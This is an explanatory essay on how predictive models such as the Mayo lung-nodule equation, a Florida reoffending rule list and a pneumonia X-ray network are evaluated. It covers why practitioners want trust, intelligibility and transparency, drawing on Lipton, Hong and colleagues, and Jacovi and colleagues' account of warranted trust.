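# Trust, intelligibility and transparency in predictive models: why practitioners want them and how they come apart

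## Predictive models and how they are judged

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known about it, such as whether a spot on a lung is cancer or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Hospitals, banks, courts and many others use these models when deciding what to do about a particular person. Practitioners (anyone who builds, approves or works with a model, from data scientists to doctors, loan officers and regulators) want it to predict well. Many also want to trust the model, to understand how it reaches its answers, and to be able to inspect its workings. A model can meet one of these wishes and fail another, though people often talk about them as a single wish. Knowing where a model comes from and what a test of it measures helps explain why.

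### Learning a rule from past cases

Few people write such rules by hand any more. Instead, a computer program called the learner searches for a rule that reproduces the known outcomes of past cases. Researchers call this supervised learning, and they call the recorded facts about a case its features. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines the model as a function b that turns a record x of m features into a prediction, b(x) = ŷ. The learner is a second function, which takes n such records with their true outcomes and returns b. The model captures associations, so it can use any feature that went along with the outcome in the past cases, whether or not that feature helped cause the outcome.

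Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. One long-serving example estimates the chance that a lung nodule (a round spot on a scan, up to 3 cm across) is malignant. Researchers built it from the records of 629 patients whom the Mayo Clinic in the United States saw between 1984 and 1986. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, give the equation in full:

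x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoking history + 1.3388 × earlier cancer + 0.1274 × diameter + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

P = e^x / (1 + e^x)

Age is in years and diameter in millimetres. The other four features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Spiculation means the nodule has a spiky edge. The total x is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer.

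For a 65-year-old smoker with no earlier cancer and a smooth 15 mm nodule in the upper lobe, age contributes 65 × 0.0391 = 2.54, smoking 0.79, diameter 15 × 0.1274 = 1.91 and location 0.78. These sum to 6.03, and adding the starting value of −6.83 gives x = −0.80. The odds are e^−0.80, or 0.45 to 1, and the probability is 0.45 / 1.45, about 31%. A spiky edge would raise x by 1.04, multiply the odds by 2.8 and bring the probability to 56%. A given weight always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but how much it changes the probability depends on where the patient started. A spiky edge would take a patient at 2% only to about 5.5%.

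Doctors use cut-offs to act on the result. *The Value of a Seven-Autoantibody Panel Combined with the Mayo Model* cites American guidelines that favor watchful waiting for estimates below 5%, a needle biopsy from 5% to 65%, and surgery above that. The patient above would get a biopsy with or without the spiky edge. If the patient had both the spiky edge and an earlier cancer, the estimate would be 83%, and the guidelines would favor surgery.

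A decision tree works by questions instead of sums. Each answer leads to a further question until a branch ends in a prediction. A rule list lays the questions out in a single column, and Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, point out that any tree can be rewritten as a list and any list as a tree. Their best-known list predicts, from records in Broward County, Florida, whether someone will be rearrested within two years. This is the entire model:

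1. Aged 18 to 20 and male: yes.
2. Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences: yes.
3. Otherwise, more than three past offences: yes.
4. Everyone else: no.

The first line in the list that fits a person determines the prediction. Among 19-year-olds with no past offences, a man gets a yes and a woman gets a no. A 30-year-old man gets a no with three past offences and a yes with four. The learning algorithm chose the list by minimizing errors on past cases, with a penalty for complexity, and produced a proof that no other list built from the same conditions would do better on that measure.

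Neural networks are much larger. A network takes in raw numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel), forms many weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to another layer that does the same. The last step often converts log-odds into a probability, as in logistic regression. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error on past cases. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network of this kind on chest X-rays, starting from weights learned from ordinary photographs. Such a network has millions of weights, and none of them corresponds to a plain concept such as "smoker".

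### Accuracy and AUC

A flexible enough model can fit its training data by memorising it. Guidotti and colleagues cite an experiment in which standard image networks fitted training pictures with random labels, where there was no pattern to learn. Success on the training data is therefore little evidence that a model will do well on new cases, so practitioners judge it on test data held back from training. Zech and colleagues, for instance, used 70% of the patients from two hospital systems for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, with each patient's X-rays kept in a single group.

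A model's accuracy is how often, or how closely, its predictions match known outcomes in cases not used to train it. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of accuracy when the event being predicted is rare. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 3.3% of them. A model that predicted no sepsis for every patient would have been right about 97% of the time but detected no cases.

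Medical researchers therefore tend to report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that had the event than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks five of the six pairs of sick and healthy patients, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

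The measure can be used to compare very different methods. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* (Wulaningsih, Villamaria and colleagues, 2024) pooled 17 studies and found 0.86 for neural networks, 0.83 for doctors and 0.79 for clinical equations such as the Mayo model. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap heavily, and one author works for a company in the industry.

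The AUC measures only ranking, though. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the order would be the same, but no woman's estimate would reach the 10% at which surgeons usually choose the more extensive operation. The division would ruin the model's calibration, which is the match between estimated probabilities and how often the event happens.

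The AUC also doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, which is a medical judgement that a ranking of patients doesn't include. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful. In the sepsis study, for example, the model had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but with the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

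### Why a score holds only for cases like those tested

The Mayo equation had an AUC of 0.83 on the 419 patients used to fit its weights and 0.80 on the 210 held out for testing. Du and colleagues report an AUC of 0.653 in a Chinese population, and *Prediction Model for Lung Cancer in High-Risk Nodules Being Considered for Resection* reports 0.644 in another Chinese group. AUC depends on the patients as well as the equation. Similar patients are harder to rank, and those in the second group all had nodules that already looked suspicious enough for surgery, so the lower AUC there need not mean that the equation is wrong about Chinese patients in general.

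This problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train and test a model and the cases it is later used on. The passage of time alone can cause it. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned the risk of death from COVID-19 before there were vaccines and would badly overestimate it afterwards. Using a model at a different hospital often causes distribution shift too. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data, with AUC falling by 0.1 or more for nearly a quarter of them.

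The pneumonia network shows that a model can score very well on held-back data and still do worse when the data shift. On held-back X-rays from the two hospital systems that had supplied its training data, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its AUC was 0.931. On X-rays from Indiana it was 0.815, with a wide margin of error because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The higher figure partly reflected the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining them, would have had an AUC of 0.861. A network can easily learn to tell the two systems apart, and one that Zech and colleagues trained to do so was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each. When they scored the pneumonia network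 on one hospital system at a time, its AUC fell to 0.805 and 0.733.

They then tested the suspicion directly by assembling training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose at those hospitals but not in Indiana.

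Van Calster and colleagues therefore separate internal validation, on new cases from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, on people from another place, period or setting. Performance can be much lower in external validation. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled external tests on 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Wong and colleagues found 0.65 to 0.84 for the same version at their four health systems. A hospital considering buying the model could learn little from any of these numbers about how it would perform on its own wards. *When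 Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the users and conditions of a test are part of the claim. For example, results for a self-driving car tested on certain roads in certain weather apply only to those roads and that weather.

### Opaque models and post-hoc explanations

None of these tests required anyone to look inside the model. The hospitals that checked Epic's sepsis scores needed only the scores and the patients' later diagnoses. This helps because many models are black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out, but the workings in between are secret or too complex to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats secrecy and complexity as two separate ways a model can be a black box, and a model can have one without the other. Epic's first sepsis model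 was a logistic regression, like the Mayo equation, but it was proprietary. The pneumonia network has a published design, but its millions of weights would be too complex to follow even if a reader had all of them.

For models like these, researchers have developed post-hoc explanations, which account for a prediction after the model has made it, often using a separate method and without examining the model's inner workings. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes several forms. A second model may write a sentence justifying the prediction. A heat map may mark the regions of an image where a change would most affect the output, or the system may show a doctor past tumours that the network treats as similar to the present one. Another common approach is to fit a small, readable model to the large model's outputs and present the small model as the explanation. Rudin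 objects to calling this an explanation, since the small model may reach the same answers in a different way.

### What the test score leaves out

Computing accuracy or AUC requires only a model's predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton inferred that if people have these scores and still ask for an interpretation, they must care about something the scores don't measure. On this account, people want interpretability because a model can do well on a test set without doing well at what matters once it is in use.

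Part of the gap exists because some goals are hard to quantify. An employer wants a hiring model to find productive people and also to be lawful and ethical, but nobody has a formula for the last two. Distribution shift also contributes to the gap. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the hypothetical example of a collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball will do very well on held-back photographs from the same collection. Its score won't show that it would mislabel a pumpkin, but inspecting its rule would.

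Some of these gaps can be narrowed by better measurement, without looking inside the model. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting net benefit, which adds a point for each patient a model rightly sends to treatment and subtracts a fraction of a point for each one it sends wrongly. The treatment threshold sets that fraction (one ninth when the threshold is 10%), so the score reflects how much each kind of error matters. External validation can similarly measure how well a model works at a different hospital. Lipton also expects better measures to close part of the gap. The case for interpretability is strongest for the gaps that remain after people have measured what they can.

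It also matters which kind of interpretability they are asking for. Lipton found that the word has no agreed meaning. Some researchers apply it to models whose mechanism a person can follow, others to opaque models that come with an explanation afterwards. A neural network with a heat map is interpretable only in the second sense. The first sense also combines two properties, transparency and intelligibility. A model is transparent if its workings are open to inspection, and intelligible to a particular person if that person can grasp how it gets from inputs to predictions. The Mayo equation is transparent because anyone can look it up, but a patient who doesn't know what a logarithm is may not find it intelligible.

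## The reasons practitioners give for wanting to understand a model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* collects from the research literature five things people want from a model that a test score doesn't give them: trust, insight into causes, good performance in new conditions, useful information beyond the prediction, and fairness. Practitioners also mention finding faults, meeting legal duties and letting someone contest a decision.

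Better metrics or more testing would satisfy some of these wishes, but others require seeing at least part of how the model works. A hospital or bank choosing a model may therefore be able to get what it wants from an opaque one by testing it more thoroughly.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields that included banking, healthcare, social media and manufacturing. Seventeen of the practitioners were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers started with acquaintances and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability or had to present models to others. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why practitioners want to understand models, but not of how many do.

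### Trust in the model and trust between colleagues

Nearly everyone in those interviews mentioned the need to trust a model. Lipton doubts that trust is a reason for understanding one. If trust only means confidence that the model will predict well, a good enough test result should provide that confidence, and understanding the model would not add to it.

Trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and for that it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss five cancers in a hundred. If they miss the same five, the hospital would miss no more cancers by letting the model read the scans alone. If the model misses five that any radiologist would have caught, a radiologist should keep checking. The hospital can find out which is true by comparing the two sets of errors, without looking inside the model.

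Trust between colleagues is harder to build with numbers. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that it took years to win over the legal, compliance and fair-lending teams that oversaw the work. Those teams had to defend each model to their superiors, so the data scientist gave them plots and other material for this purpose. As the teams grew more comfortable, they gave the data scientist more freedom in choosing models. The head of a consulting firm found that clients respond far better to use cases and anecdotes than to mathematics.

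This kind of trust can grow without any new evidence that the model deserves it. A few interviewees implied that including an explanation was comforting as a sign of due diligence, whether or not it could account for a given decision. A design manager at a software company worried that when enough colleagues say everyone can trust the AI, others tend to go along and build on it.

In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) showed twenty students with some machine learning experience screenshots from an IBM AutoML product, software that builds predictive models automatically. It had produced four models for approving loans. Each student saw, in random order, a basic packet that included the models' performance figures and a fuller packet that added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had constructed new features. With the basic packet, 3 of the 20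 said they would put one of the models into real use, compared with 16 with the fuller packet. Average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and average understanding from 3.6 to 4.0.

Willingness to deploy a model correlated more strongly with trust (r = .67) than with understanding (r = .38). Trust could account for about 45% of the variation in willingness to deploy, and understanding for about 14%. These figures may overstate how much more trust matters, because one of the trust questions was whether the student could depend on the tool, which is close to asking whether they would deploy its models. The students also rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they were right. With only 20 people, the gap between the two correlations is uncertain too.

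The same students then sorted 27 cards, each naming a kind of information, by how much it mattered for trust, and they put performance metrics first. This fits Lipton's argument, except that every student already had those metrics in the basic packet, and 17 still declined to deploy anything. Good metrics seem to have been necessary for their trust but not sufficient.

### Learning from what the model has learned

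Some practitioners build a model but have little interest in its predictions. A data scientist at a social media company told Hong and colleagues about a model that predicted which users would come back, based on the parts of the service they had used. The purpose was to learn what goes along with coming back, so accuracy mattered only up to a point. A researcher in manufacturing had a model that detected abnormal behavior in oil pumps. Stopping a pump costs money and a manager will ask for the reason, so the researcher wanted to know which factor was behind the failure, to justify the stop and prevent another failure.

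The company can't learn what to change about its service from any metric of how well the first model predicts returning users. Someone has to examine the relationships the model has found, and the useful ones may not be the strongest. The head of the consulting firm said that the most important features are usually banal, but that the fifth or sixth may be something new that the client can influence.

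Seeing those relationships still doesn't establish causes. Lipton notes that some unrecorded factor may lie behind both the feature and the outcome. Keen users, for example, may be more likely both to fill in their profiles and to come back, in which case pressing everyone else to fill in a profile would achieve nothing. The model gives the company a hypothesis about causes, which the company then has to test on users rather than on the model. It could prompt a random half of its new users to complete their profiles and compare how many in each half return.

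Other practitioners want the prediction but need more information to go with it. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. The name of a conference may be good advice, but it doesn't let the student combine the advisor's knowledge with their own. Doctors are often in this position. A data scientist building a tool for hospitals told Hong and colleagues that a ranking of 200 features was useless to doctors, who wanted the few things they always look at, preferably ones they could change about the patient. Interviewees in healthcare and finance thought reasons mattered most when the model and the expert disagree, because without reasons the expert has no basis for reconsidering.

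Meeting this wish takes more than a metric, but it doesn't always require showing how the model works. Lipton points out that a diagnostic model can help a doctor by bringing up similar past cases, even though these don't explain the model's mechanism. Whether the extra information improves decisions still needs to be tested by comparing doctors who have it with doctors who don't.

### New conditions and hidden faults

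A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere wants to know whether the model will work on its own patients. The hospital can test this directly through external validation if it has enough records of patients with known outcomes.

Testing is weaker when the new conditions don't exist yet, and sometimes using the model creates them. Lipton mentions a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment. They might lose that treatment if doctors acted on the rating. Lipton also mentions credit scores that borrowers can raise without becoming any better at repaying. Records from before the model came into use can't contain these effects. A cautious trial could reveal them but would do some harm to the people in it. A doctor or lender who could read the model's rule might foresee these problems, which is one of the better arguments for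 wanting to understand a model.

Inspecting a model for errors only works if the person inspecting it knows the subject. Hong and colleagues found that model builders rely on experts in the field to spot correlations that make no sense. One interviewee, a physician working on a model that predicts deaths in hospital, didn't consider high accuracy enough. The team also had to prevent catastrophic misclassifications that could leave a critically ill patient in intensive care without treatment. Deciding which errors are catastrophic takes medical knowledge, but once a doctor has done so, the team can measure how often they occur.

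Debugging similarly combines looking and testing. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites earlier research in which engineers in several fields used explanation tools mainly for debugging and developing models. An overall score can show that a model has got worse, but not why. Many of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed start by collecting cases where they know what the model should do and cases where it is likely to struggle, then check its output on each. They can do all of this with a black box. The design manager defined useful interpretability as being able to vary the inputs and see what the model does, rather than turning the black box into a glass one.

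Knowing what caused a fault helps practitioners repair it, but they were uneasy about the tools available for finding the cause. The data scientist in finance had tried LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the large model's behavior around it. The results changed from run to run with the random starting point. SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature, was consistent, but the data scientist would not go as far as calling it good enough. A data scientist at a software company described problems that could come from either the model or the system around it, such as settings carried over from the last time. The "grueling part" was working out which was to blame, and even a perfect understanding of the model would have settled only part of that.

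### Fairness

Courts use models to predict reoffending, and judges may consult these predictions when deciding whom to release. Lipton observes that accuracy and AUC offer little assurance that such a model doesn't discriminate by race, so people who demand fairness often end up demanding interpretable models. A data engineer at a major bank told Hong and colleagues about having to convince a risk officer, before a model went ahead, that it was needed and wouldn't introduce bias. In heavily regulated industries, model builders and auditors sometimes write a document together at that stage to explain what each feature means and why using it wouldn't break the law.

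More specific metrics can help considerably here. An auditor who has the predictions, the outcomes and a record of who belongs to which group can compare error rates between groups. The auditor can also submit two records that differ only in sex and see whether the prediction changes. It would change for some young people under the Florida rule list. Anyone who reads the first line of the list will learn this with less effort, and will also notice rules that a tester might not have thought to try. Reading is the more thorough check for a short model, though an auditor has little choice but to test a network with millions of weights.

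Neither approach is enough if the recorded outcomes are skewed. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. If the police already patrol some neighborhoods more heavily, they will record more crime there, the forecasts for those neighborhoods will rise, and the police will send more officers there. Even if the model predicts recorded crime very well and is a formula short enough to print on a card, someone has to know how the police gathered the data to see the problem.

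### Contesting a decision

At a bank, people most want reasons when a loan is refused. The head of AI at a firm that lends to businesses told Hong and colleagues that staff must be able to justify a refusal to the customer. Staff also like granting loans, so they look for reasons that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. A high AUC doesn't help with either task, because it doesn't show whether the model was right about a particular applicant.

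Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that lets someone contest a decision. It must present clear reasoning based on propositions that could be false, and there must be some natural way to challenge those propositions and change the decision if they are false. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports an example of a simple explanation a customer might get, that the answer is no because their balance is too low. This meets the first condition, since the customer can check the balance. If the bank said only that the model had scored the application at 0.43, the customer would have nothing to dispute. The balance explanation meets the second condition only if the bank will correct its records and rerun the application, which depends more on the bank's procedures than on the model.

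European law now requires something close to this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes its ruling in a case where a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, whoever is responsible for such a check must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data went into the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, the firm must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. *EU AI Act Article 86* describes a separate right to a clear explanation from the organisation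 using a high-risk system, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems concerned until 2 December 2027. The new right may have little practical effect before then.

A firm can often find out how different data would have changed a result by changing the inputs to an opaque model and running it again. Describing the procedure actually applied is harder if nobody can follow it, and more testing won't help. Contestability is therefore a stronger reason than most for wanting at least a partial view of the model's workings. However, the customer needs a correct account of one decision, in terms they can check, and even a complete view of the model might not provide that.

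### Whose demand it is

Many of these accounts come from people who build models, describing what other people want. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues, perhaps correctly, that a black box would be unsuitable for intensive care because the doctors and nurses meant to use it would never want to unless someone explained it to them.

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) invented a typical speech in which a developer insists that doctors will reject a neural network's diagnosis unless they hear the reasons for it. Lipton complained that researchers kept repeating such claims, though few had asked doctors what they wouldn't accept. It also matters whether a model could meet the demand. If customers wanted the system assessing their loan applications to understand what a loan is, no explanation technique could help, because supervised learning doesn't produce that kind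 of understanding. Lipton also dismissed the reply that people can't explain their own decisions, since those who say so still ask other people for explanations.

For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most distrusted the software they already had, largely because it was so often wrong, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore it. But the majority had no particular wish to understand how future AI reached an answer, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor, who already had too much to deal with, wanted to know less. A few did want explanations, for instance to learn an algorithm's weaknesses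 or to reassure patients.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found more support for explanations among 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care units. The clinicians valued explanations for complex or unfamiliar cases, and some thought junior staff needed them most. The researchers concluded that explanations are critical for establishing trust at first and matter less as people gain experience with a tool. When two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert, the disagreement didn't much bother the clinicians, provided the alert was accurate.

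Both studies are small, and the clinicians were mostly talking about tools they had never used. None of the Australian group had worked with an AI-driven tool. The British answer also assumes a guarantee of high accuracy, which a hospital can't get from a test done somewhere else. Even so, many of these clinicians would accept an unexplained answer from a system that had been shown to work, so the doctor who won't accept one seems less typical than the speech suggests.

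In finance, some of the demand for explanations comes from regulators. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025, most of them in Europe, and found that they treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a model. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability wouldn't get approval. Another interviewee said explanations were mostly for the regulator, and one working under a weaker regime was rarely asked how the model worked. Practitioners also have to explain models to colleagues. One data science team showed SHAP charts to a bank's business staff, who couldn't follow them because they were used to regression coefficients. The team had to turn the charts into plain descriptions before anyone would act on them.

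In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 to increase trust and 18 to debug a model (they could choose more than one goal). Only three mentioned compliance, although a very large share of Hong and colleagues' interviewees had called it a main reason. Much of the difference is probably due to the samples, because Hong and colleagues drew heavily on banks and healthcare companies, while *Position* included academic researchers. Twenty-six of the 34 found the explanations at least moderately helpful, but 15 said they didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good, and eight had either not checked that it matched the model's behavior or had assumed that it did.

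## What it means to trust a model

Many practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used an explanation method to increase trust. Whether this aim was sensible depends on what they meant by trust and whether their models deserved it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton distinguishes four possible meanings of trust, which call for different kinds of evidence.

### Four meanings of trust

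Trust can mean confidence that a model predicts well. Lipton argues that a good enough test score would then make understanding the model unnecessary, which is hard to fault if the test cases resemble those the model will be used on. Yet when students saw performance figures for IBM's loan models, most declined to deploy any model on the strength of those figures. Either they meant something else by trust, or they wanted to know something they couldn't learn from the score. A score is an average, so a loan officer who knows that a model is right about 90% of applicants doesn't know whether it is right about a particular applicant.

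Trust can also be a feeling of ease. Lipton notes that people may be more comfortable with a model they understand, even if understanding it serves no obvious purpose. The Mayo equation has only six familiar features, so a doctor in China could feel as comfortable with it as one at the Mayo Clinic, although it ranked Chinese patients much less accurately than American ones. Hospital staff may need to feel comfortable with a model before they will use it, but their comfort isn't evidence that the model works.

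Trusting a model can also mean being confident that it serves the user's actual goal, which may differ from the outcome it was trained to predict. A police chief could trust a model to forecast recorded crime but not to guide officers to where people most need them, because the records partly reflect where officers already patrol. Testing the model on more of the same records wouldn't show whether it was guiding officers to the right places.

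Finally, trust can mean being willing to give the model control, which depends on where it makes errors as well as how many it makes.

### When to hand over control

Suppose a person and a model each judge whether the same 1,000 scans show cancer, and each gets 900 right.

If the person and the model are wrong about the same 100 of the 1,000 scans, they agree on every case, so a person checking the model would never find a reason to overrule it. Letting the model decide gives the same 900 right answers and frees the person for other work.

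If the person and the model have no errors in common, both are right about 800 of the 1,000 scans. They disagree about the other 200, and each is right about half of those. Handing control to the model still gives 900 right answers, but the two together could in principle get all 1,000.

Lipton says there may always be an advantage in keeping human supervision when a model fails on cases that people get right. In this example, the supervisor improves on the model only by picking the right answer in more than half of the disagreements. A person who overrules the model in every disagreement ends up with their own 900 right answers. Tossing a coin over each disagreement also gives 900 on average, the 800 they agree on plus 100. Picking correctly in three out of four would give 800 + 150 = 950. The hospital would then have to decide whether 50 more right answers justify having a person read all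 1,000 scans, since finding the disagreements requires the person to judge every scan. It would also matter whether those 50 were missed cancers or false alarms.

Most real cases will fall between these two. If the errors were unrelated, the person and the model would both be wrong about roughly 10 scans and would disagree about roughly 180, so together they could get at most about 990 right. The model's accuracy is 90% in every version of the example, so the hospital can't use that figure to decide whether to keep the supervisor.

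### Trust in a contract

Lipton distinguishes several meanings of trust without settling on one. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) build a definition, starting from one that sociologists use for trust between people: A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and A accepts being vulnerable to B's actions.

Trusting a model requires being vulnerable to its mistakes. A loan officer who uses a credit score risks approving someone who later defaults. To trust the score, the officer must want to avoid that outcome and recognise that it could happen. The applicant is vulnerable too, to a refusal or a higher interest rate than they deserve. Someone with nothing to lose may have an opinion of the model but isn't trusting it. By this definition, many experiments on trust measure something else. Jacovi and colleagues looked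 at seven sets of language tasks commonly used to study explanations and judged that only two or three were both laborious enough for people to need help and serious enough for a mistake to matter. Similarly, the students who rated IBM's loan models were looking at screenshots and had no money at stake.

On this account, people trust a model in order to anticipate what it will do when the outcome is uncertain. They can anticipate wrongly and still trust the model. The definition therefore has to specify what they are anticipating, which includes more than that the model will be correct.

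Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a yes-or-no model that is right half the time. Suppose it assesses 500 salaried loan applicants and 500 self-employed ones, and gets 90% of the salaried applicants right but only 10% of the self-employed, for a total of 450 + 50 = 500 right answers out of 1,000. A bank that knows only the overall figure should ignore the model, but one that knows the breakdown can use it for salaried applicants and have staff assess the rest. The bank could even reverse the model's answers for the self-employed, which would make 90% of those right too and bring the total to 900. Knowing the breakdown would not help if the model's answers were random, but here it lets the bank trust the model with half of the applicants, even though the model's overall accuracy is unchanged.

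They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than on its general performance. This goes a little too far. Someone using a model that is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 can count on a right answer almost every time without knowing any pattern. For models that make more mistakes, though, they correctly identify what the loan officer was missing. The officer may not have to look inside the model to get it. A tester who split the results by type of employment would find the pattern, and well-calibrated probabilities would also show which answers were doubtful. An explanation is most useful when nobody would have thought to split the results that way.

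People rely on models for more than correct predictions. Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for any behaviour that a user expects a model to maintain, such as protecting private data or treating racial groups alike. They argue that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, and that anyone discussing trust should say which one. The contract includes the conditions of use. For example, a medical model may fulfil it for patients like those in its training data but not for patients with rare features. They quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman, who was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents but crash on long ones, so whether he trusted it depended on the task.

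Three of Lipton's meanings of trust fit this scheme as different contracts: that the model will predict well, that it will serve the real goal, and that it will be safe to use without human oversight. Feeling at ease with a model doesn't fit, because a person can feel that way without believing that the model will do anything in particular.

### Warranted trust

Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Trust is the user's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the model, and either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, in which case changing how well the model can keep the contract would, in principle, change how much the user trusts it.

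Trust in a model is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so a user can trust a good model without that trust being warranted. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces. A user who trusts a model because of its interface may be trusting a good model and may never come to harm, but would have trusted a bad model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a well-designed interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

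One proposed test, based on the definition of warranted trust, is to measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse or better (or replace it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The more trust rises and falls with the model's quality, the more of it is warranted. The study of IBM's loan models didn't do this. Extra charts and diagrams raised the students' average trust, but to find out how much of the rise was warranted, researchers would have to show the same kinds of chart with worse models and see whether trust fell. The test also needs to give people a fair chance to notice the change. A doctor who never learns how the patients fared may keep trusting a model that has become worse.

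Philosophers who write about trust between people make a different distinction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is justified if it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the trusted person is in fact trustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies this distinction to AI and points out that trust can be either one without the other. For example, if a programmer trusts a good tool by luck, that trust is well-grounded but not justified.

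The opposite mismatch is more worrying for a hospital. The pneumonia network did very well on held-back X-rays, so a hospital in Indiana might reasonably have expected it to do as well there, but it didn't. The hospital would have had some justification for trusting the network, even though the network couldn't do what it was trusted to do.

Warranted distrust is valuable for the same reason. No model satisfies every contract that people might want, but a user who knows which ones it violates can still use it for the rest. An explanation method that lowers people's trust in a bad model is working as intended, so people should aim to increase trust only if they already know that the model warrants more.

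### Reasoning and record

Jacovi and colleagues say that warranted trust in a model can come from its reasoning or from its record. They compare trust based on reasoning to believing a doctor who cites respectable studies, and trust based on the record to believing a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses.

Trust based on reasoning requires the user to understand how the model actually reaches its answers and to recognise that the method is a good one. Anyone can follow the four-line Florida rule list, but a reader who knows nothing about reoffending can't judge whether more than three past offences is a sensible threshold. The user doesn't need to know everything about the model, however. Someone who is sure that the number of commas in a text has nothing to do with its meaning gains some grounds for trust by learning that a model ignores commas.

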